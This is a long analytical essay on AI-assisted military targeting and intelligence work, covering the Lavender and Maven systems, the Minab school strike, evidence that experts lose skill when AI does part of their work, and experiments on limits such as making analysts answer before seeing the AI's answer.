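If the officers' account is accurate, automation bias is only part of the explanation. Commanders who know that one name in ten is wrong, and strike anyway, have decided how much error to accept. The *New York Times* reported in December 2024 that an order on the first day of the war let officers risk killing up to 20 civilians in a strike. A commander under such an order could also have accepted a hasty review of a list drawn up by hand.

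The reviews were short partly because of staffing. Thirty people could have given each of the 37,000 names ten minutes in about 26 eight-hour days. Whether that would have saved many lives depends on whether the reviewers had evidence from outside Lavender and whether their superiors would have let them reject targets. A cap by order, under which analysts build a case against a person before seeing the machine's rating, would have supplied that evidence. It would also have produced far fewer targets, so commanders who wanted many targets would have had a strong reason to drop it.

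Elke Schwarz, a political theorist at Queen Mary University of London, told Arab News that AI can make people feel less responsible for mistakes and so more willing to use force. If so, the software might have influenced the commanders' policy as well as the reviewers' attention. The reporting from Gaza doesn't test this, because it doesn't include a comparable Israeli campaign fought without the software.

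### Maven and the air campaign against Iran

Project Maven's object-detection software is now part of the Maven Smart System, which Palantir builds for the Pentagon. The system combines satellite imagery, drone video, radar data and intercepted signals in one display, classifies possible targets and recommends weapons. The Army's 18th Airborne Corps did much of the early work with it. According to a 2024 study by Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University, the corps claimed that about twenty people using Maven could match the output of the targeting cell of some two thousand people in the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

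A hundredfold saving in staff would be a strong argument against caps, but the claim concerns output, and the corps' own evaluations of accuracy were less favourable. In 2024 Maven identified objects correctly 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts, according to Kane and Chaudhry. These figures are for Maven and the analysts working separately, so they do not show how well the twenty people did with Maven's help. They are also two years old, and nobody outside the programme can say whether the gap has closed.

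Intelligence officials have set a goal of using Maven to make 1,000 "high-quality" targeting decisions an hour. If twenty people shared that work equally, each would have 72 seconds per decision. A force that cut its targeting staff to twenty would also have too few people to do the work if an enemy disabled the system, and for the same reason it could not adopt most kinds of cap later.

The United States and Israel began their air campaign against Iran on 28 February 2026, and American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Kane and Chaudhry write that Central Command used Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, within Maven to generate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets in that period. They put the pace at more than double that at the start of the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (2026)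 cites a lower figure from the *Washington Post* of hundreds of strike coordinates.

Admiral Brad Cooper, who led the campaign, has confirmed only that his staff used "a variety of advanced AI tools" to process data. He said the tools cut some work from hours or days to seconds, and that humans would always make the final decisions on what to shoot. His statements don't establish how many of the 1,000 targets analysts had prepared before the war, or how long anyone spent checking each one.

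### The school at Minab

On the first day of the campaign, Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). Other counts are as high as 168.

The site's history is fairly well established. The school building once stood inside a compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. Satellite images examined by Amnesty International show that a wall went up between the two sometime between 2013 and 2016. Military Times reports that by 2026 the school had a website and was active on social media. A playground and sports markings were visible from above.

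Evidence about what happened inside the targeting process is weaker, because most of it comes from Bloomberg's interviews with unnamed officials who took part in the Pentagon's investigation. They said that small failures had accumulated. The White House had demanded an overwhelming assault, which shortened the time for finalising targets. The intelligence on the site was out of date. The Pentagon had cut the teams that work to protect civilians, and those teams never reviewed the school.

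An intelligence analyst noticed some of the changes at the site as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system that wasn't connected to the main targeting database, according to The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike*. If that is right, a human had caught the error seven years earlier, and the finding went unused because of poor record-keeping.

The officials also blamed overreliance on AI. Some Central Command staff expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. When it raised no flag, they were evidently reassured. The aircraft experiments could not test this form of automation bias.

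Hindustan Times reports that Palantir said it was not responsible for the data in the system or for spotting gaps in the intelligence, and that there was no evidence its software was to blame. This reply is compatible with the officials' account, because staff could have relied on Maven to detect stale intelligence even if its makers never meant it to. After the attack, Palantir built tools to re-examine the intelligence behind targets and flag inconsistencies that human reviewers may have missed.

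It is still unclear whether AI picked the school as a target. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that Maven recommended the site. Former military officials told the news site Semafor that humans were to blame because people had given Maven the outdated data. Both accounts could be true, since software that ranks sites from a database will also rank sites the database describes wrongly. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike, according to The Next Web.

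Officials told Bloomberg in September that the Pentagon's investigation had been nearly complete for months, but *Newsweek* reported that the findings were still unreleased on 26 November. The United States has not publicly accepted responsibility. United Nations investigators concluded in September that there were reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a war crime.

Removing Maven would not have corrected the database, and staff with the same deadline and less help might have checked even less. A more promising cap would require analysts to describe what a recent picture shows at each site before they see the database's label. The playground would then probably have led an analyst to question the label. At ten minutes per target, 21 analysts could check 1,000 targets in one eight-hour shift if they had recent pictures of every site.

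That is a small burden, but the White House's deadline might have led commanders to waive the check. Palantir's new tools might also have caught the discrepancy, which supports giving staff more AI help of the right kind. The two remedies would work well together, because a person looking at a picture and a program comparing records are likely to miss different things.

### Why these cases give no rates

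Investigators study disasters, but thousands of uneventful decisions leave little public trace. No one investigates when a targeting officer rightly accepts the software's advice, and an officer who rightly rejects it may never find out that he was right. One famous exception is Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer who in 1983 declined to report a computer's warning of five American missiles as a confirmed attack. He reasoned that a real first strike would involve hundreds or thousands. Sunlight on clouds had triggered the false warning. His decision shows that a person can catch a machine's error under extreme pressure, but not how often people do.

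Even for the Patriot, whose record has unusually good numbers, the error rate depends on what the errors are counted against. Two of the 11 engagements by American units, or 18 percent, hit friendly aircraft. Across the 41,000 allied sorties, the system destroyed about one friendly plane per 20,000. The Defense Science Board estimated that batteries could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, so the rate per observation was lower still. None of these figures measures how often crews accepted a wrong classification that they could have caught, which is the rate that matters most for deciding on a cap.

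It is also hard to separate reliance on AI from the other causes. At Minab, the tempo, the old data, the missing civilian-protection review and the trust in Maven all contributed to the mistake, and removing any one of them might have prevented it. The officials who listed these causes did not publicly rank them and had reasons to spread the blame, just as Palantir has reasons to deflect it. In Gaza, the reported review times could reflect trust in the software, pressure for more targets or the commanders' tolerance for civilian deaths.

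The Pentagon could get closer to an answer from its own files. Investigators could take a random sample of the 13,000 strikes made in 38 days of the campaign against Iran, establish what stood at each site, and see how the error rate varied with how long staff had reviewed the target and whether Maven had proposed it. The comparison would be imperfect, because staff probably spend longest on the targets they find doubtful. It would also require records of who checked what, and Kane and Chaudhry doubt that the Pentagon kept them.

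## Do analysts lose skill when AI does part of their work?

The Army attributed its Patriot officers' loss of skill to what they had practised, not to automation. AI could weaken analysts' skills in three ways. Experienced analysts may get worse at work they no longer do, recruits may never learn it, and both may not know how well they could do it without AI. These problems need different remedies. An experienced analyst who is out of practice might recover after a refresher course, while a recruit who never learned the work would need the full course. An analyst who overrates her ability won't see why she needs training.

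### Why the person in reserve gets the least practice

The classic account of this problem, Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), examined industrial plants where computers ran the process. Designers automated whatever they could and left the operator to do the rest, mainly monitoring the system and taking over when it failed. A failing plant usually needs unusual handling, so the operator needs more skill than average at that moment, but he has had less practice than the people who used to run the plant by hand.

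Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, applied this to reasoning as well as manual control. She argued that people recall knowledge efficiently only if they use it often, and learn how a process works only by acting on it and finding out whether they were right. She also reported a concern that automated plants were relying on operators who had learned by running them manually, which the next generation would not have done. Similarly, an intelligence unit could wrongly judge an AI tool safe because its current staff catch the errors, if those staff learned the job before the tool arrived.

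Operators also need an up-to-date picture of what the plant is doing. Manual operators sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before a shift to build one. An analyst who has read only AI summaries for a month may lack such a picture of her region when the network fails, even if she has lost none of her skill. She would have to read the reports to build one, since a refresher course wouldn't help.

Bainbridge drew on other researchers' studies and on examples from industry, so she explains why skills should fade but not how fast. Plant operators may have only seconds to act, whereas an analyst writing an estimate often has days to look things up, so the comparison fits watch officers and targeting staff better. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because people rarely have to step in.

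### Experienced doctors with the AI switched off

The best-known measurement of whether experts lose skill when AI does part of their work comes from colonoscopy. Doctors search live video of the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and AI can mark suspicious spots on the screen. Like imagery analysts, the doctors have to notice small abnormalities in images that are mostly normal.

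*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish clinics in the three months before and the three months after AI was introduced in late 2021. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged almost 28 years' experience. They found at least one adenoma or cancer in 226 of 795 patients (28.4 percent) before AI was introduced and in 145 of 648 (22.4 percent) afterwards. This fall of 6 percentage points had an uncertainty range of 1.6 to 10.5 points, and it remained after adjusting for patients' age and sex.

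The study had no comparison clinics that went without AI, so something else might have caused the fall. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the clinics used the spare capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists. Examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Busier doctors may have searched less carefully, or the new patients may have had fewer adenomas. In the later period, even examinations with AI found adenomas in 25.3 percent of patients, a lower rate than the same doctors had achieved alone a few months earlier. Either the doctors had lost more skill than the AI could make up for, or the patients had fewer adenomas.

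Lack of practice is an unlikely explanation, because the clinics switched the AI on and off by date and the doctors did almost half of their later examinations without it. If the decline was real, they had more probably got used to waiting for the software's marks instead of searching for themselves. Budzyń and colleagues cite an experiment in which doctors moved their eyes less during colonoscopy when they had AI, but this was measured while the AI was on. A military unit that turned off its software for one shift a week would give its analysts much less unaided work than these doctors had.

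A real decline in skill could also distort trials of AI. Budzyń and colleagues point out that a trial will overstate the benefit of AI if its unaided doctors have already become worse at working alone. The same could happen in a military trial that took AI away from half of a staff that used it every day.

*Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial in a medical journal, describes a longer study with more reassuring results. The study, by Okumura and colleagues, covered three years and more than 4,700 matched examinations at one centre. Doctors' detection without AI did not decline. Those who already found adenomas in at least 25 percent of patients improved, even when they worked without AI, while the detection rates of weaker doctors did not change. However, the research team included developers of the AI system, and none of the doctors were beginners. This study and the Polish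 one could both be right if doctors search less actively in their first months with AI and then adjust, but the Polish study ended too early to show whether they do.

A lower detection rate may also reflect a change in what doctors pay attention to. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues call this "skill reallocation" in a letter about the Polish study, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025). When AI looks for polyps, doctors might spend more effort on exposing hidden parts of the bowel and deciding what to do next. The Polish doctors found about as many advanced adenomas per unaided examination after AI arrived as before (0.063 against 0.062), so they may have kept the more important part of the skill. But these rates are based on only about 40 growths after and 50 before, too few to be sure.

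Budzyń and two co-authors replied in the same exchange of letters that their study was hypothesis-generating rather than definitive. They also cited research in which heavy automation had weakened pilots' manual skills.

Pilots' reasoning is more relevant to analysts than their hand-flying. Stephen Casner and colleagues tested airline pilots in a simulator and found that their hand-flying was stronger than their reasoning about the flight, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display. The pilots were tested only once, so the study doesn't show how much either skill had declined. But an analyst's job is almost all reasoning, so if the pattern holds, most of it is vulnerable.

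### Learning the job with AI

The Polish doctors had learned to search long before they had AI, whereas many of today's recruits will have it from their first day. Researchers can also study beginners more rigorously, because they can randomly assign who gets AI.

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, gave 52 programmers two tasks that required a code library they had never used. Half had access to a chatbot that could write the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. The chatbot group scored 4.15 points lower out of 27 and had not finished the tasks reliably faster.

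The gap was widest on questions about debugging, which means finding and explaining faults in code. Programmers without AI had run into more errors and had to fix them, which probably taught them how to debug. This is worrying if beginners are expected to become supervisors of AI, since supervisors mainly have to find faults.

Quiz scores differed greatly with how people used the chatbot. The twelve who relied on it to write or fix their code were in groups that each averaged under 40 percent. Another twelve mostly asked about concepts or wanted explanations along with the code, and their groups each averaged 65 percent or more. Two of these twelve had the chatbot write the code and then questioned it until they understood, and they averaged 86 percent. The groups are tiny, and people who ask for explanations may be keener learners anyway. Shen and Tamkin, who did the work in a fellowship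 programme run by Anthropic, gave the quiz straight after the tasks, so it doesn't measure what people remembered later.

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) found that people did worse on their own after a session of only 10 to 15 minutes with a chatbot. Volunteers recruited online solved fraction problems, some with access to a chatbot that had the answers. The researchers then removed the chatbot without warning and set three more problems. People who had had access to the chatbot solved 57 percent of these, compared with 74 percent for people who had worked unaided throughout, and skipped problems almost twice as often.

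That experiment probably exaggerated the gap. Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who had solved fewer than three of the practice problems, which removed weak participants from the unaided group but kept those who had copied the chatbot's answers. They corrected this in a second experiment, with a final sample of 585 people, by testing everyone beforehand. The gap shrank to 71 percent against 77, and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically reliable.

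In that second experiment, 61 percent of the people with AI said they had used it mainly to get answers, and they solved 65 percent of the final problems. Those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76 percent, about the same as the unaided group's 77. People who had the chatbot but said they never used it solved 89 percent, although they had no more help than the unaided group. Stronger or more motivated people had evidently chosen not to use it. Some of the difference between kinds of user therefore comes from their ability or motivation, and the hint users' score doesn't establish that hints are harmless.

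People don't forget how to subtract fractions in fifteen minutes. The volunteers had missed some practice and perhaps got used to quick answers, and their pay didn't depend on accuracy. A staff officer with lives at stake would presumably give up less easily. But she might use AI for years, and an experiment this short can't show whether the effect builds up.

Making AI easier to get may add to the problem. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), participants solved logic puzzles unaided, then with AI available on request, then unaided again. They asked for help more often when it was easier to get, and those who asked did worse once it was gone. A policy of maximising AI assistance would make help as easy to get as possible. As with the fraction problems, though, the people who asked for help may already have differed from those who didn't.

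*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) covers a much longer period, following 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for programming practice and contests, from 2018 to 2025. Stronger signs of AI use were associated with slower improvement among most users, but not among those linked to the rosters of two elite competitions. Among newer programmers who reached one of those competitions, a bigger shift towards AI-like practice was associated with better performance in tests without AI. The study's explanation is that tests without AI screen out people who let AI do their practice for them and admit people who learn from it. The study can't prove this because it infers AI use from patterns in the records and did not assign anyone to use AI. But a supervisor who sees only finished, AI-assisted work has the same difficulty telling whether a recruit is learning or copying.

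### Losing track of one's own ability

AI may keep analysts from noticing that they are out of practice, so they may not ask for a refresher or a second opinion. In Shaw and Nave's study, people solving puzzles were more confident when they used a chatbot, even though it was often wrong. Defense One describes similar research from Princeton, in which a popular chatbot's tendency to agree with people made them more confident without bringing them closer to the truth.

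*Sooner or Later, Someone Is Going to Need to Think* (2026), by a teacher of senior military officers, describes a hypothetical analyst who finds out she has lost skill. She has drafted assessments with AI for 18 months when a general asks her to explain her reasoning in a meeting without laptops, and she can't reconstruct it. Her work had looked good all along, so neither she nor her supervisor had any reason to worry.

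Real people may be more aware than that. When Shen and Tamkin asked their programmers how much they had learned, those who had used AI gave lower ratings, which matched their quiz scores. Perhaps people can tell that a session taught them little and still be too sure of the answer in front of them. Asking analysts to predict their unaided scores before a test would measure their awareness directly.

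### What intelligence units could lose

Some people in American intelligence argue that language models differ from earlier tools, such as better sensors or faster databases, because they influence an analyst before she has reached a conclusion. If she asks a model why an enemy brigade has moved and it gives three explanations, she may weigh all three carefully and never think of a fourth. A reviewer checking the finished report for mistakes wouldn't notice the gap, because every sentence in it might be true.

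They also worry about mentoring. Junior analysts learn partly by taking half-formed judgments to a senior colleague, who asks why they trust a source or what evidence would change their minds. If a chatbot answers their questions and tidies the draft first, the senior colleague sees fewer mistakes and has less to discuss, so the report may improve while the junior analyst learns less. This argument is based on how analysts work, not on measurements, but it fits Heuer's remark that some of the CIA's best analysts became good after failing early. It also fits the case of the programmers who learned to debug from their own errors.

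Shen and Tamkin cite studies of call centres, consulting and writing in which less experienced workers usually gained most from AI. A headquarters that prioritised immediate gains would therefore give the tools first to the analysts who still have the most to learn.

Emelia Probasco, whose 2024 study covered the Army's use of Maven, considers what happens to military decision-making as the Pentagon brings more capable AI into operations and training in her *Foreign Affairs* essay *How AI Could Hollow Out the U.S. Military* (2026). Training matters because armed forces promote from within. A force that has software do its lieutenants' analysis will still need some of those lieutenants to be experienced colonels in twenty years.

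*Sooner or Later, Someone Is Going to Need to Think* reports a difference that a teacher already sees among senior officers. Those who learned by solving hard problems on their own still challenge the AI and notice when it has framed a question badly. This is a classroom impression, and officers who reach that level are a selected group. But it is what Bainbridge would have predicted for a generation that learned to do the work without automation, and these officers' skill may lead commanders to underestimate the risk to the next generation.

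### When analysts start to think alike

A group of analysts can lose variety in its reasoning even if no member becomes less skilled. Language models are trained to predict likely text, so they produce common phrasings and arguments more often than rare ones. If most analysts consult the same few models, their own reasoning may converge.

*The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* (Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani, 2025) reviews the evidence behind the warning Dehghani gave Defense One. In research it describes, people using ChatGPT came up with more ideas and more detailed ones than people working unaided, but their ideas were less varied. In another experiment, participants wrote with a model that researchers had set up to favour one side of a question, and their answers to a survey afterwards moved towards that side.

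Relying on the same AI system could make an intelligence unit less accurate even if it makes each analyst more accurate. In an invented example, three analysts each judge correctly 70 percent of the time, and their mistakes are independent. A majority of them will be right 78 percent of the time (0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.784). If all three instead follow the same AI system, which is right 75 percent of the time, each analyst improves, but they are all wrong about the same cases, so the majority is also right only 75 percent of the time. A supervisor who compared only individual scores before and after would miss the unit's decline.

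The loss would be smaller in a real unit, because analysts who share sources and training already make some of the same mistakes. If the AI were right 85 percent of the time, the unit would gain by following it. Sourati and colleagues mostly review evidence from everyday writing and brainstorming, and they say long-term studies are lacking. They also note that models can produce a wider range of views when asked, though perhaps still narrower than that of a real group of people.

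Some uniformity is useful, such as the fixed terms for probability in the American analytic standards. But uniformity does harm when analysts have to assess rival explanations, because a unit can't compare explanations that nobody has thought of.

### Which skills does checking a machine require?

Some skills are not worth keeping; few people would want imagery analysts to go back to measuring ships on film by hand. Van de Sande and colleagues argue that handing part of a job to AI becomes unsafe only when an institution fails to preserve the abilities people need when the software is missing, degraded or misleading. For analysts, a practical test is whether someone who had lost a given skill would still notice when the AI's answer was wrong.

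Converting map coordinates, formatting source references and removing duplicate reports pass this test easily. A second program can check the work, and mistakes are usually obvious once someone looks. Other tasks are harder to check, such as judging whether an informant could have known what he reported, thinking of an explanation that the draft leaves out, or noticing that an expected report never arrived. Software can help with these too, but an analyst who can't do them herself has no grounds for rejecting its answer.

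Many clerical tasks also teach the people who do them. Summarising forty patrol reports is tedious, but it is how a staff officer learns what a normal week looks like in a district, which she needs to know to recognise an abnormal one. Bainbridge's operators learned how their plant behaved through routine work, and the programmers learned debugging by dealing with errors. The dullness of a task is therefore a poor guide for a commander deciding whether people can safely stop doing it.

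Analysts could spend the time AI saves them on harder thinking, as supporters of maximising also expect, but only if their superiors let them. In the invented shift, the analyst with full AI help spent the time she saved checking more drafts, and managers have little reason to prefer reflection when the Pentagon rewards AI use. AI may not save much time either. Some programmers in Shen and Tamkin's study spent up to 11 minutes of a 35-minute session writing questions to the chatbot.

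There is better evidence that AI can teach. Besides the strong doctors who improved, Liu and colleagues cite a trial in which high school students who practised mathematics with GPT-4 did worse when they later worked without it, while a version designed as a tutor reduced the harm. The design of an analyst's software may therefore determine whether it teaches her or replaces her practice, and a staff tool built to deliver finished reports quickly is not designed to teach.

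### Following analysts over time

None of these studies followed military analysts. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) explains why it is hard to get good evidence of how AI affects skill at work. Usage records can cover huge numbers of people but don't measure what they learn, and the experiments that do measure learning are small. The Pentagon's counts of GenAI.mil users are usage records.

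A useful study would test analysts without AI before their unit received a new tool, and every six months afterward for several years. The tests could use old pictures and reports whose meaning the unit has since confirmed. Some units would get the tool a year later than others, providing the comparison that the Polish study lacked. Researchers would score veterans and recruits separately, with and without AI, and include cases in which the AI was wrong. If a veteran's score fell, they could give her a few days of practice and test her again to see how quickly her skill returned.

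The study does not need to be large. Researchers would need about 770 judgments from each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a drop in accuracy from 80 to 74 percent at the usual level of statistical significance. If each analyst judged twenty pictures, each group would need 39 analysts. In practice, the groups would need to be somewhat larger, because one person's answers tend to resemble each other.

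Getting people to work without AI might be harder. In Shen and Tamkin's first trial run, 35 percent of the programmers who were supposed to work unaided used AI anyway, and about a quarter still did after explicit warnings. Shen and Tamkin had to switch to another recruitment platform, where they could check screen recordings. A military version of the study would have to test analysts on computers with no AI installed.

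## Which limits on AI help preserve judgment?

Until someone runs such a study, the case for each kind of cap rests on short experiments, military exercises and practices borrowed from other professions. Researchers have tested caps on order, which make people think before they use the AI, much more than the other kinds. There is fair evidence that these caps reduce over-reliance in the moment, but very little on whether any cap maintains an analyst's skill over several years.

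### By task: the brigade at Fort Polk

During an exercise at the Joint Readiness Training Center at Fort Polk, Louisiana, the 3rd Brigade of the 101st Airborne Division used AI for the paperwork of planning and left the choice of plan to people, which is close to a cap by task. Three captains on its staff, Chris Lajeunesse, Joseph Palazini and James Tulskie, described the approach for West Point's Modern War Institute.

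When an order arrived from division headquarters, software extracted its stated and implied tasks, constraints and deadlines. Within an hour, the staff checked the results and sent the battalions a warning order, which is advance notice of a mission. Another tool drafted the mission analysis, but officers decided which tasks were essential, what to assume and how much risk there was.

The plans officer, the commander and the operations officer then built the courses of action by hand at a map. In the twelfth hour of planning, the plans officer put on a headset and talked through the operation for twenty minutes, while intelligence and fire support officers added details. Half an hour later, software had turned the transcript into a first draft of the brigade's order in the Army's format. The staff also used AI to update timelines as the plan changed and to suggest awkward questions, such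 as what would happen to the artillery plan if the main attack broke through 30 minutes early.

The brigade produced three complete orders in about 23 hours each. Army staffs are supposed to use no more than a third of the available time and leave the rest to subordinate units, so this pace suits an operation that begins about 69 hours after the order arrives. The captains write that most brigades at a training centre are much slower, but they give no figures. No other staff planned the same missions without AI for comparison, so a strong team might have been nearly as fast on its own. The captains also don't report whether the orders were better than those the brigade would have written by hand.

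The AI drafts contained wrong unit names, inverted phase lines (the map lines that mark stages of an advance), invented names for control measures, and travel times off by 30 to 60 minutes. Any of these could have led to a missed link-up or troops firing on their own side. The section chiefs caught these errors, which the captains attribute to training and discipline. But the captains could list only the errors that somebody noticed. An outside team would have had to check the finished orders against the originals to estimate how many got through.

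The captains want brigades to write limits on AI into their standing procedures before an operation puts them under pressure. They would prohibit AI from writing the commander's intent, the decisive operation or any product that needs a commander's approval "without explicit human validation". This wording could require human review without limiting what AI writes, because an officer could have software write the commander's intent and then validate it. The brigade's own practice was stricter, since the plans officer never asked AI for a course of action. A cap by task needs to specify who writes the first draft as well as who approves the product.

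The German trial and Vaccaro and colleagues' review of generative AI give some support for dividing the work this way. The main weakness is that the early tasks influence the later ones. If the software misses a task implied in the division's order, officers may carefully build a plan for the wrong mission. One officer could guard against this by reading the whole order before opening the software's list of tasks, which would also give him practice at reading orders.

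### By order: answering before seeing the machine's answer

A cap that requires the analyst to answer first is easy to build into software, which can hide the AI's answer until she has recorded hers. A weaker version hides the answer only until she asks for it. Researchers call such designs cognitive forcing functions, features that interrupt people before they quickly accept an answer and make them think.

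*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three limits on AI help with 199 people recruited online. Participants looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and chose a replacement. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75 percent of the time. The limits required participants to answer before seeing the AI's suggestion, click to see it, or wait 30 seconds for it. In other rounds, they saw the suggestion and explanation immediately or had no AI.

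| | No AI | Advice shown at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Found it when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

The forcing designs reduced over-reliance, but participants still followed the AI's wrong answers almost half the time. They would have done better on those questions with no AI. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) notes that overall accuracy in this experiment hardly changed, because forcing also makes people follow less of the AI's good advice.

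When the AI was right, people found the ingredient about 72 percent of the time if they saw its advice at once and about 67 percent with a forcing design. Forcing therefore lowered accuracy by 5 percentage points when the AI was right, but raised it by 19 when the AI was wrong. The published averages imply, as a rough estimate, that forcing improves overall accuracy only if the AI is wrong more than about 21 percent of the time. If the software is more reliable than that, the better reasons for making analysts answer first are to give them practice and to give the unit an independent check.

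Results for the three designs did not reliably differ, so the experiment does not favour answering first. The reduction in over-reliance was too small to be reliable when participants had to get both the ingredient and its replacement right. Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex. Those who liked and trusted a system less tended to do better when it was wrong, so user satisfaction is a poor way to choose between designs.

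In one test, professionals who made a provisional diagnosis before seeing the AI's assessment reported fewer of the AI's findings but were no more accurate. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), 19 veterinary radiologists each examined 40 X-rays for 33 possible findings. Eleven saw the AI's assessment with the image, and eight saw it only after making a provisional diagnosis. When the AI flagged a finding, the first group reported it 71 percent of the time and the second group 65 percent. Both groups averaged about 190 seconds per image, and their accuracy was almost the same, at 91 and 90 percent. The AI alone was 94 percent accurate.

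The radiologists who answered first then largely ignored the AI. They changed only 70 of their 10,560 diagnoses, about 5 percent of those where the AI had disagreed with them. They rated its advice useful on 17 percent of images, compared with 36 percent in the other group, although with so few participants the difference could be due to chance. Recording a judgment first had made them more independent without making them good at reconsidering. An intelligence unit could therefore send disagreements with the AI to a second analyst, who has no earlier answer to defend. *Who Goes First?* suggests something similar when a radiologist and the AI disagree about a critical finding.

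Intelligence analysts usually have to write an argument from conflicting documents. *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (Zhi, Kumar and Lee, 2026) used a task closer to that. The 393 participants received seven documents about a polluted water supply, including a leaked company estimate and a campaign pamphlet, and wrote an essay on whether a city council should accept the polluter's offer. They had either 10 or 30 minutes and could use a chatbot throughout, only in the first third, only in the last third, or not at all.

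When people had 10 minutes, those who had the chatbot from the start wrote better essays. Those who had it only at the beginning averaged 3.80 points for valid arguments and use of sources, compared with 2.75 for people without it. When people had 30 minutes, those who started alone tended to do better. People who had the chatbot from the start remembered less of the documents than those who never had it. People who got it only at the end made about as many arguments as those working alone, and their arguments were less one-sided.

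This is the best evidence that a cap on when in a task analysts may use AI should depend on how much time they have. An analyst with a day to write an estimate could read and draft alone, then use AI to look for what she has missed. A watch officer with ten minutes would probably do better with AI from the start. However, Zhi and colleagues tested members of the public on one task, and an analyst who already knows her region might need less help in a hurry.

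Answering before seeing the AI's answer may protect analysts less when the AI is good at arguing. In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024), people who had committed to an answer then saw an explanation of why theirs was worse than the AI's. They followed wrong advice about as often as people who saw the AI's answer first. Today's chatbots can produce such a rebuttal to any analyst's draft. Units could reduce this danger by having the software show its answer without criticising the analyst's, at least until someone else has compared the two.

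Designs that let people request AI advice have a weaker record than designs that make people answer first. The people in Shaw and Nave's puzzle experiments chose when to consult the chatbot and still followed most of its wrong answers. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* tested both requested and automatic advice, and both made people less willing to admit ignorance. Requiring people to request advice evidently does little if they do so as soon as the question gets hard.

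The content of AI assistance may matter more than its timing. *Beyond Recommendations* (2024) had airline pilots choose where to divert a flight. In one scenario, the system favoured an airport without considering the traffic there. One of eight pilots without AI picked that airport, compared with six of eight who saw the AI's recommendation. With two other interface designs, the numbers were four and three. Groups of eight are too small to rank the designs, but the result suggests that software could supply information without naming a preferred answer.

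Another approach is to show people the AI's plan and make them answer questions about it before they accept it. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested this on 214 people doing writing tasks with AI. One group had to identify the plan's hidden assumptions, much as Sherman Kent taught analysts to do with their own. That group missed the fewest errors, but the difference from the group with no questions was not statistically significant. After the researchers adjusted for differences between participants and tasks, the assumptions group's feedback was less accurate. Staff officers may therefore gain little from answering standard questions about a finished plan.

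*AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of 373 people in which three forcing designs did not reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations on psychiatric judgments about violence. *Who Does What?*, a review of how people use language models in decisions, adds that such designs may sometimes make automation bias worse. A unit that adopts a judge-first rule should therefore test it on its own past cases with known answers.

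### By time: going without the tool for a while

Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996), in *Effects of Adaptive Task Allocation on Monitoring of Automated Systems*, directly tested returning an automated task to people for a while. Participants used a flight simulator for three 30-minute sessions. They steered and managed fuel by hand while a program monitored the engines, and they had to notice when the program failed.

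All the groups caught few failures in the first 40 minutes. The researchers then gave some participants the engine task for 10 minutes before handing it back to the program. Afterwards, these participants caught significantly more failures than those who never took over the task. Another group, whose members took over the task only if they had been monitoring poorly, also improved.

This experiment did measure whether people catch the machine's errors once they have it back, which is the relevant outcome. But it measured alertness over about an hour, which was too short for anyone's skill to fade. The benefit may not last, since the Polish doctors appeared to get worse at working alone despite regular practice without AI.

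In a 2013 safety alert, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) encouraged airlines to have pilots fly by hand when conditions were suitable, because constant use of automatic systems could weaken their ability to recover an aircraft from trouble. Practicing in quiet periods keeps the risk low, and a military headquarters could similarly schedule work without AI on routine days. The FAA recommended manual flying but did not require a set amount. In 2016 the Transportation Department's inspector general found that the agency was poorly placed to determine how often airline pilots flew by hand, so it could hardly tell whether its advice had preserved their skill.

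The US Navy made a similar decision about navigating by the stars. The Naval Academy dropped the subject from its required courses in the late 1990s, when satellite navigation seemed to have made it unnecessary, and restored it in 2015 as a precaution in case an enemy disrupted the satellites. The Navy does not appear to have published any test of how well officers could fix a ship's position years after the course.

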